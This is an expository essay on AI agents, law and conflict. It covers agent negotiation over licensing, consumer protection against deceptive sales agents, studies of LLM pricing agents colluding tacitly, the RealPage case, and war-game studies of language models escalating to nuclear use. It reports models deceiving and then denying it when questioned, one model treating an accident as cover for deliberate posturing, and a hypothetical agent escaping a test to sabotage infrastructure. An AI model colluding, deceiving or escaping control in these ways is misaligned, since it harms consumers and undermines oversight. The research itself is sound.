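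Unlike large publishers, a photographer with 300 pictures usually cannot afford to negotiate. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that AI agents negotiate access, credit and payment for creators, which would make each negotiation much cheaper. They warn that the agents might fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude, and want legal rules, technical protocols and public oversight to correct these failures.

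Cheaper negotiation does not remove the problem of private information. Suppose that a licence to use the photographer's pictures is worth $600 to an AI developer and would cost her $400 in lost sales. Each agent has only its own side's figure and treats the other's as equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. Each names a price in secret, and if the developer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the standard equilibrium, which achieves the 84% above, the developer's agent offers $483 and the photographer's asks for $517. They make no deal, although both sides would have gained at $500.

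The same assumptions allow a comparison of several arrangements:

| Arrangement | How often a licence results | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile licence goes ahead | 50% | 100% |
| Best voluntary procedure | 28% | 84% |
| Standard price of $500, which either side may refuse | 25% | 75% |
| Compulsory licence at $500, which the owner may not refuse | 50% | 75% |

**Default terms** save time because the agents don't have to draft a contract for every picture. A standard price does slightly worse than the best bargaining in the table, but it may do better once the cost of millions of negotiations is included. The law's default also matters. The EU lets owners opt out of having their works mined for data, while a bill in the US Senate would require their consent first. Opting out requires the owner to act, and Jurcys and Fenwick report criticism that an opt-out does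 little for individual creators.

**Disclosure** deals with the cause of the problem. If the developer had to show how often its system used the photographer's pictures, her agent could estimate what they were worth to the developer. The EU emphasizes transparency about training data for a similar reason: owners who know a company used their work can demand a deal. Developers will resist revealing how much they would pay, since an owner who knew that would ask for nearly all of it.

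**Mediation** can help agents find the best procedure. A mediator could ask each side for its value in confidence and announce only whether there is a deal and at what price. In the example, it could not do better than 84% unless it also checked the values or added its own money.

**Collective licences** let one organisation license thousands of works together. The total value of a large collection is usually easier to predict than the value of one work, so each side has less to hide. Creators also share the cost of negotiating. However, the organisation can become powerful, and price agreements between competitors raise problems under competition law.

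Compulsory licences prevent owners from holding out, but somebody has to set the price. In the table, a quarter of these licences cost the owner more than they are worth to the developer. The result would be better if licensing rarely reduced an owner's other sales, and worse for artists who object to AI training at any price.

### Manipulation and open threats in consumer law

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. For example, it could cover an AI sales agent that invents a medical danger to get a pensioner to spend her savings on useless pills.

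Ana would find it hard to rely on this ban. Overpaying by $300 is probably not significant harm. In addition, the lie about the other buyer misled her agent, but the Act protects the decisions of people. A court could say that the lie distorted her decision through the agent, but the Act's text does not settle this.

The ban also does not mention open threats. Someone who reads "pay or we tell your landlord" understands her situation, so the message does not obviously impair her ability to make an informed decision. The Act separately bans exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in harmful ways, which would cover some threats but not most. The laws on extortion and duress may still apply, and so may the EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices. The directive forbids businesses from using harassment or coercion against consumers and requires no proof of significant harm,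 but it does not generally protect one business from another.

A right to cancel is often more useful than any of these rules. Consumers in the EU usually have 14 days to return something they bought online from a business, without giving a reason, so Ana would not have to prove that anybody lied or made a threat. American law has no general equivalent.

### Logs, small losses and choice of law

Legal claims about lies and threats depend on the messages the agents exchanged. Asking the agents what they said is unreliable. When questioned after Smith and colleagues' deception tests, one model admitted its false statements only 18% of the time, while another always did. Like the matplotlib case, such cases need a log that neither side can alter. A marketplace could keep the log and release it when a dispute arises, but it would then also hold a lot of information about what its customers are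 willing to pay.

Most people deceived by an AI agent will never look at its log. Suppose a retailer's agent invents a rival buyer to overcharge 300,000 customers by $30 each. The retailer gains $9 million, but no customer will hire a lawyer over $30, and most will not know they overpaid. Such a case is worth bringing only for a regulator or for customers suing as a group. American companies often prevent group lawsuits through contract terms that require each customer to go to private arbitration alone, and courts generally enforce those terms.

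Regulators could test sales agents with software that poses as shoppers with different budgets, ages and levels of patience. These tests are cheap to run, and a thousand test purchases would reveal a pattern that no single customer could see. Sales agents might detect the tests and behave better during them, so regulators would also need access to real conversations.

Sellers can weaken the rules through the contract. UNCITRAL's protection against unexpected actions applies unless the parties agree otherwise. A marketplace could therefore make every user accept all the risk of their agent's actions, and Ana's agent might agree to this without telling her. The contract may also choose the law of a country that never adopted the protection.

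EU law limits the use of this tactic against consumers. A trader that directs its business at the country where Ana lives cannot use a choice-of-law clause to remove the mandatory protections she has there. Businesses have much less protection. If Ana had bought the piano for her café, she might have to sue Ben abroad, under a foreign law her agent had accepted.

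## Pricing algorithms and the law on agreements between competitors

A bargain can also succeed at other people's expense. If the only two petrol stations in a town both keep their prices high, the owners earn more and drivers pay more. Competition law can punish the owners if they agreed on the price. Pricing software may keep prices high without an agreement, because each program can learn that the other will retaliate against a price cut.

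### How the fear of a price war keeps prices up

Two well-known experiments use the same model of a market, in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁ per round. The final 1 in the formula represents customers who buy from neither firm. Solving the model gives these results:

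| What the firms do | Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chooses its own best price, given the other's | 1.47 and 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge what a single owner of both firms would | 1.92 and 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| The first undercuts and the second does not react | 1.66 and 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

The first firm gains about 7.5 by undercutting the high price for one round. If the second firm then starts a price war that lowers both prices to 1.47, the first earns about 11.4 less per round than before. Even one round of price war costs it more than it gained, so a firm that expects retaliation will keep its price high.

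The price war also hurts the second firm, just as carrying out a threat usually hurts whoever made it. But the second firm doesn't have to state its threat, because the first firm can infer it from how its rival reacted in the past. Software can make retaliation faster. If a manager checks rival prices every Monday, a competitor that undercuts the firm can get up to a week of extra sales, while a program can respond within minutes.

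### Experiments with pricing software

Much of the concern began with a 2020 experiment by the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello. Their pricing programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to, and they punished price cuts with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds.

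Sceptics doubted that firms would use such programs, which need long and costly training and are easy for competitors to exploit. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, therefore tested language models, which come already trained. Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent's prompt included both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes, but not the demand formula or the fact that its rival was a computer. The agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit and could not exchange messages.

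Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated the importance of profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both sets, but the first led to higher prices and to total profits close to what a single owner would earn. A manager could therefore raise prices by including a sentence that looks innocent.

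To find out why, the researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. But fear of price wars is probably not the whole explanation, because the agents mentioned them in only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans.

In an August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report similar results with the newer model GPT-5.2. Agents can also collude by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to sell divided the market without being told to and without communicating directly.

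*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that such experiments usually pit identical or nearly identical agents against each other in very simple markets. Fish and colleagues answer part of this objection, because their results held when the two firms used different algorithms or faced unequal demand. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that most studies also involve only two sellers. Theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows, so the results may apply to two hotels on an island but probably not to forty sellers of phone cases.

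Language models have not been setting prices long enough to provide much field data, so the best evidence from real markets concerns older software. In German areas with two competing petrol stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is what one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other. But the stations chose when to adopt the software, so something else that changed at the same time may have raised margins.

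### Why competition law needs an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Under European law, price-fixing similarly requires some form of coordination between firms. Two petrol station owners commit a crime if they agree to charge $4 a gallon, but generally not if they reach that price by watching each other's signs, even though drivers pay the same.

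One practical reason courts draw this distinction is that a judge can order the owners to stop meeting, but can hardly order them to ignore a price that anyone can read from the road. Two independent pricing programs are in the same position as owners who watch each other's signs.

Competitors can also coordinate through an intermediary without speaking to each other, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. If both owners give their sales figures to the same consultant, knowing that she will use them to set both prices, a court may find an agreement. The US government used a similar argument against a company that recommends rents.

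### The RealPage case

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords each day. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that its software let landlords share confidential information and align their rents. The department added six landlords to the case in January 2025. According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in three of the state's metropolitan areas.

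Landlords did not have to follow the recommendations. The MortgagePoint's *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025) quotes RealPage's lawyer as claiming that the private data had lowered rents. He said that tenants typically pay less than the advertised rent, so software that used only advertised rents might recommend rents that were too high.

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing. REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software* lists the main terms:

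- RealPage may train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.
- It must stop surveying the market for competitively sensitive information.

A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). The settlement lasts seven years but could end after four.

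The settlement's term on price cuts may matter as much as its limits on data. In the experiments, agents avoided undercutting partly to avoid a price war. A feature that stops landlords from lowering rents also prevents undercutting, even if no landlord fears retaliation. The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, asked in *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) how the settlement would prevent RealPage from setting common pricing rules. Its concern is reasonable, because two landlords who use the same formula may raise rents together even if neither sees the other's data.

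A judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). In October another court approved payments totaling $359.9 million by 41 landlords to settle renters' claims. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that about $222 million is left after approved deductions, mostly lawyers' fees, but before administration costs. The payment formula uses estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, which would be $30 to $195 a month on a rent of $1,500. The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the court did not rule on whether they had overcharged anyone.

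The renters' claims against RealPage itself continue. Several states are also pursuing their own claims, and a court in the District of Columbia has cancelled the March 2027 date for a jury trial there (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). At the end of 2026, renters had money from landlords but no judgment on whether the software had fixed rents.

### California's law and the clause on coercion

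California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to all markets. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", which the law defines as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term (definition quoted in Morgan Lewis, *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard*, 2025).

The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which was already illegal. It also forbids using or distributing one while coercing someone else to adopt the price it recommends, even if there is no conspiracy. A booking website might break the second rule by hiding a hotel from search results until the hotel charges the recommended price.

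AB 325 does not define "coerce". The law firm Pillsbury notes that the legislative materials describe coercion as penalising a firm that declines a recommendation. As with other threats, whether something counts as a penalty depends on the baseline. Suppose a software company charges landlords $500 a month, but $300 if they accept at least 90% of its recommendations. A landlord who ignores the recommendations has either missed a discount or paid a $200 penalty, depending on which price a court treats as normal.

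Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that the law may add little in practice because a violation still requires conspiracy or coercion. The law does make lawsuits easier to start, since a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. But it would probably not apply to two shops whose separate programs learn to avoid undercutting each other.

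### New York's ban on rent-setting algorithms

New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only residential rents. It defines a "coordinating function" as collecting prices or similar data from two or more landlords, processing the data by computer, and recommending rents or other lease terms (New York State Senate, 2025). Subsection 2 forbids companies from using software that performs this function to help landlords agree not to compete. Under subsection 3, a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on the software's recommendations has made an unlawful agreement.

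Subsection 3 therefore removes the need to prove that landlords agreed with each other. Its wording could even cover a landlord who asks a chatbot to study public listings and suggest a rent. On 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the subsection, as described in Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026). The judge treated software recommendations as commercial speech and found that the state had probably restricted too much of it, because the law does not distinguish between public and private data.

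| | California's AB 325 | New York's rent law |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | All | Residential rents |
| Data | Public and private | Public and private |
| What makes use illegal | Conspiracy or coercion | Knowing or reckless use by a landlord is enough |
| Position in late 2026 | In force | Attorney general cannot enforce the landlord clause for now |

The court said its decision was a close call, and the attorney general has asked it to reconsider. The order does not affect subsection 2 or stop tenants from suing landlords under subsection 3. A New Jersey law that takes effect in July 2027 instead bans landlords from paying for a coordinator's services, and bans coordinators from facilitating parallel pricing as well as agreements.

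### Telling customers about personal pricing

Since November 2025, another New York law has required merchants to tell consumers when they use an algorithm and personal data to set individual prices, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). For example, an online shop might charge more to a woman whose searches suggest she needs a black dress for a funeral tomorrow.

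The rule gives her a reason to look elsewhere, though it doesn't change the price. The notice will help her less if every shop prices this way, or if customers see it so often that they ignore it. Retailers challenged the rule as compelled speech, but a federal court dismissed their case in October 2025, according to Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*.

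### Data bans, audits and tests of the outcome

Regulators could restrict what pricing software may use or do, which would avoid the question of whether competitors made an agreement. A ban on sharing private data is fairly easy to state, and inspectors can check a supplier's databases. But firms can replace much of the private data with information they buy. Under the July 2026 judgment proposed by the Justice Department (2026) for another landlord, Willow Bridge, information would not count as private merely because it requires a paid subscription. A data ban also would not have changed the results of Fish and colleagues, whose agents learned nothing about their rivals except prices.

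An inspector could audit a shop's pricing agent by running it against a simulated rival, cutting the rival's price and seeing how the agent responds. Matching a price cut is normal competition, so the inspector would need to look for a response that goes further. In the model market, a firm whose rival charges 1.66 earns the most in that round by charging about 1.55. A price of 1.40 would look more like punishment, although the firm could say it was trying to win new customers.

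The firm could also change the agent's instructions after the audit. In the experiment, a sentence or two in the instructions made a large difference to prices, so auditors would need a log of every change to the instructions and the model. The log would also help the firm's own lawyers. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

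Under a test of outcomes, regulators would ignore the software and check whether prices are too high. This could catch high prices set by independent programs without any agreement. However, regulators would have to estimate a competitive price without knowing each firm's costs and demand, and firms could exaggerate their costs. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 local markets are collusive, and a test correctly flags 90% of those but also flags 10% of the others. It would flag 45 collusive markets and 95 markets without collusion. Investigators could use such a test to decide where to look, but if regulators fined the firms in every flagged market, most of those markets would have no collusion.

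Businesses object that broad rules would forbid useful tools. Software that recommends a lower rent when 20 flats are empty in January helps both the landlord and the next tenants. California's legislators tried to protect such uses by not restricting a firm's own pricing tools, but this also protects the independent programs that worry economists. Banning features that block price cuts would do less harm to honest users, because landlords could still choose whether to lower the rent to fill an empty flat.

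## Threats between states and human control of weapons

Competition law works because a government can fine a company or jail its managers. International law forbids governments to threaten one another with force, but no authority has that kind of power over them. AI adds to the problem because a government could make a nuclear threat more believable by letting a machine carry it out.

### What international law forbids

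Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or independence. Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence against an armed attack. A threat is generally unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A government may therefore warn that it will fight back if a neighbour invades, but it may not demand a province from that neighbour under threat of invasion.

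Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. In March 1939, German leaders threatened to bomb Prague unless the Czechoslovak president signed away his country's independence. A treaty obtained that way today would be void. The rule resembles duress in contract law but is narrower, because it covers only the threat or use of force. A treaty that a poor country signs under threat of losing aid generally remains valid.

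Nuclear deterrence depends on a standing threat, so the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether such threats are ever lawful. According to the Court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, threatening or using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But the judges could not decide whether it would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake, which is the situation nuclear powers most often cite to justify their weapons. This part of the opinion passed only on the casting vote of the Court's president, according to Irish parliamentary records (Oireachtas, 1996). The opinion gives no support to a state that uses nuclear threats to take territory.

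The opinion is advisory, and even the Court's binding judgments are hard to enforce against a major power. The Court can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The Security Council can enforce a judgment, but any of its five permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons, can veto enforcement. The United States used its veto this way in 1986, after the Court ruled against it in a case brought by Nicaragua. In practice, a state that makes an unlawful threat has more to fear from sanctions, or from other countries arming its target.

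### Why a government might automate a threat

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably bring nuclear retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared the problem to two climbers tied together. One cannot credibly threaten to jump, but he can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. The other may then give in to end the risk.

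Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that an automated launch system could have a similar effect, because a leader might lose his nerve when he had to order a suicidal attack, while an automated system would launch without his order. They tested this in Britain with an invented crisis in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. In one version, President Putin explicitly threatens a nuclear strike and would decide on it himself. In another, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

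| Who answered | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public, with milder wording | Yes | No clear effect |
| 117 members of Parliament | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

The politicians thought nuclear use was about equally likely in both versions, at just under 40%, but fewer of them would defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, since nobody can reason with a computer. Backing down from that threat may also have seemed easier to justify to voters.

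The evidence that automation helps a threatener is therefore mixed. The scenario also helped the threatener because respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real target would have to wonder whether the system existed and worked. It would also have to wonder whether Putin could still switch it off, since an off switch would make the threat less convincing even though it would make the system safer.

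Both kinds of explicit nuclear threat also had a disadvantage for the state making them. Compared with a vague warning, they made the public more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The closest historical example is Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, officials had to turn the system on. It then used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to monitor for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

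On this account, Perimeter was only partly automatic, because the officer still had to decide. Other accounts describe a system that could send the launch order itself. Russian commanders have said Perimeter is still in service, but outsiders cannot confirm this or determine how much of it is now automatic.

People also disagree about whether Perimeter made war more likely. Its defenders argue that it gave Soviet leaders time, because a leader who received a doubtful warning could turn the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Critics reply that it left the decision to faulty sensors and a junior officer who could not call anyone for advice.

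Perimeter also differed from the automated threat in the survey because the Soviet Union kept it secret. A secret system cannot deter an attack, so Perimeter's purpose was to make retaliation possible even if the country lost its leadership.

### What a human can do about a false alarm

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false and did not report it as an attack. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missiles.

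Perimeter probably would not have reacted to this alarm, because it required evidence of an actual explosion. The system in the British survey would have been more dangerous, because it would launch on a warning from radar or satellites. The choice of trigger can therefore matter as much as whether a human is involved.

A hypothetical example shows how much protection an officer can add. Suppose a warning system produces one false alarm every ten years, and officers correctly dismiss 99 out of 100. They would launch by mistake about once in 1,000 years, while a machine that launched at every alarm would do so once in 10 years. If the government used the machine only during crises, which added up to one month a year, and relied on officers the rest of the time, a mistaken launch would happen about once in 108 years. Even this estimate may be too optimistic, because both sides move their forces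 during a crisis, which creates more activity that could set off a false alarm.

The benefit shrinks if officers stop questioning the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's conclusion without checking it. If a warning system has made no errors for 15 years, an officer with four minutes to decide may approve whatever it recommends. The officer would still have formal control but would prevent few mistakes.

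### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) used war games to study how AI models might behave in a crisis. In each game, copies of a single language model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three settings: a neutral one, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack. Each country could choose among 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike.

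All five models tested in simulations showed some escalation that was hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues cautioned that the instructions given to the models probably affected the results.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe.

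| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents made its chosen attacks worse. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its aggression only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

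GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against the other models and rarely used nuclear weapons, but it won 75% of its games with a deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. A test without a deadline would have made it look far more cautious. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

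### Why these games are weak evidence about governments

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Conceding therefore rarely helped a model win. A real president who used a nuclear weapon would also face horrified allies, voters and generals, and might lose family in the retaliation. The models faced no such consequences.

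Governments also do not decide as a single player, because a defence minister may object to an order and an officer may delay it. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings firmly.

The games are better evidence of what a model might recommend to officials who ask it for advice. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. If a model never suggests a concession, the officials it advises may not consider one. A government could test for this before a crisis by giving a model the same situation with different deadlines and goals, and checking whether its advice changes.

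### What governments have promised

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. India has not made a joint pledge, but it told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should make this decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

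The American and Chinese leaders made a political statement, not a treaty, and it does not define human control or provide for inspections. It might allow a system that chooses the targets, recommends a strike and leaves a president two minutes to approve it. Russia, which has the most experience with automated retaliation, was not part of the statement.

In 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole system for commanding nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the opponents included Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Such resolutions are not binding, and this one has little support from nuclear-armed states. Three of the opponents had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear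 decisions, so their votes against the resolution do not mean that they want machines to launch missiles.

Broader declarations on military AI have drawn more support. Dozens of countries have endorsed a voluntary American-led declaration from 2023, which calls for responsible use of military AI under a human chain of command. About 60 countries, but not China, supported a voluntary plan agreed in Seoul in 2024, which also covers human control of nuclear decisions.

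Support for UN resolutions on military AI can also fade. In 2024, only North Korea and Russia voted against a UN text on the subject, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later, the United States joined them in voting against a similar resolution, even though that resolution only invited countries to discuss the subject in Geneva.

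| Commitment | What it promises | Legally binding? | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Spies, a leak or an accident |
| UN resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | Human control and oversight of the whole command system | No | Spies, a leak or an accident |
| Declarations on military AI, 2023 and 2024 | Responsible use under human command | No | Mostly what governments choose to disclose |
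| US–China dialogue, 2026 | Regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents | No | A cancelled meeting or an unanswered message |

### The American and Chinese incident channel

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the announcement. The White House version refers to "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version says AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

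Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what either country may build. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement left out when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to share. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries were still setting up the channel. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

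VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports specialists' views on what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, since it cannot warn the other about one it doesn't know about. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

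Such a channel could help with an accident that looks like an attack. Suppose an AI agent in an American laboratory escapes from a test and shuts down a Chinese power station. Without a message from Washington, Beijing might assume the US government had ordered the attack and respond in kind.

A government that ordered an attack could falsely call it an accident. Payne's games included this problem, because only the side that had the accident knew it was one. In one case, Claude reasoned that its opponent's ignorance of an accident gave it cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. A claim that an attack was accidental is more convincing if it comes with something a deliberate attacker would not want to provide, such as the agent's logs, the means to stop the agent or an offer to pay for the damage. The two countries would need to agree in advance on what evidence to share, because during a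 crisis each will worry about giving away secrets.

### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

Missiles are large, and satellites can photograph their silos. New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, limited each side's deployed nuclear forces and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. An inspector could check the number of warheads on a missile against the number the other side had declared. Building and hiding a hundred extra missiles would take factories, trucks and thousands of people.

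A program that launches missiles automatically could run on the same computer as one that only displays warnings. A government could remove the launch program before an inspection and reinstall it the same day. Inspectors could not rule out automatic launch by watching officers at work either, because the automatic mode might switch on only after the officers lost contact with the capital.

Inspectors could ask to read the code, but no nuclear power is likely to agree, because the inspectors might discover how to disable its weapons. This fear is reasonable, since in war games cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, many human players who had found such a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system exploited it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack.

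Hardware may be easier to verify than software. A launcher could, for instance, require two people to turn keys that complete an electrical circuit, and inspectors could examine the circuit without seeing any code. They would still have to check that there was no second connection, and that the system had not simply told the two people to turn their keys.

Domestic law can help where foreign inspectors have no access. Rivera and colleagues mention an American bill from 2023 that would require human oversight of nuclear launch decisions. Under such a law, legislators can question officials in secret hearings, and an engineer ordered to build an automatic launch system has a legal reason to refuse. The law is much less effective where the legislature cannot challenge the military.

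A government that automates its weapons to frighten others has to tell them, so its breach of a rule requiring human control would be public. Without inspections, its target may suspect a bluff, so the lack of verification hurts the threatening government too. A government that automates retaliation as insurance, as the Soviet Union did, can keep the system secret. Verification matters most for these secret systems, which can start a war by accident without ever having deterred anyone.

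### Does shared danger make the norm enforce itself?

Governments may keep these promises even without inspections, partly because each has its own reasons to do so. A mistaken launch would probably destroy the country that made it, and few leaders want to hand their most important decision to a machine. If these reasons are strong enough, a government will keep humans in control even if it thinks its rival has not, and the norm will need no enforcement.

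This argument is most convincing when applied to starting a nuclear war. It is weaker for retaliation, because a government may fear that a surprise attack will kill its leaders before they can respond. Faster missiles increase this fear. Automated retaliation has been considered outside Moscow too. In 2019 the defence writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need its own automated response system.

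Governments can reduce this pressure without an agreement by making sure their forces and chain of command can survive an attack. Britain keeps a nuclear-armed submarine at sea, carrying a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. Like Perimeter, this arrangement is meant to make retaliation possible after the leaders die, but people decide whether to launch and have time to do so. A country with few submarines and a vulnerable capital has less freedom to wait, and an unverifiable promise from its rival will do little to reassure it.

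The norm of human control is weakest for the systems that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons. AI that detects missiles sooner or plans strikes faster may give a government an advantage, and no single improvement of this kind removes the human from the decision. But after several of them, a president may have only a few minutes and a single recommendation. The 2024 statement covers only the final decision. The 2025 resolution covers the whole command system, but six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it.

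## Agreements and norms among AI developers

Before anyone relies on their AI systems in a crisis between states, AI companies could agree on how those systems treat each other. Torges argued in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) that such agreements may be necessary. He worried that two AI systems could each serve their owners faithfully and still end up in a disastrous conflict, because their developers trained them separately and gave them different ideas of an acceptable bargain.

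### Why capable and obedient systems may still fight

In 1962 neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted a nuclear war, but they came close to one over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Torges argues that more intelligent leaders could still have failed to settle the crisis, because two parties can be intelligent and not know which of many reasonable settlements to choose. Hammond and colleagues also warn that AI agents that do what their users want can still come into conflict when those users want different things.

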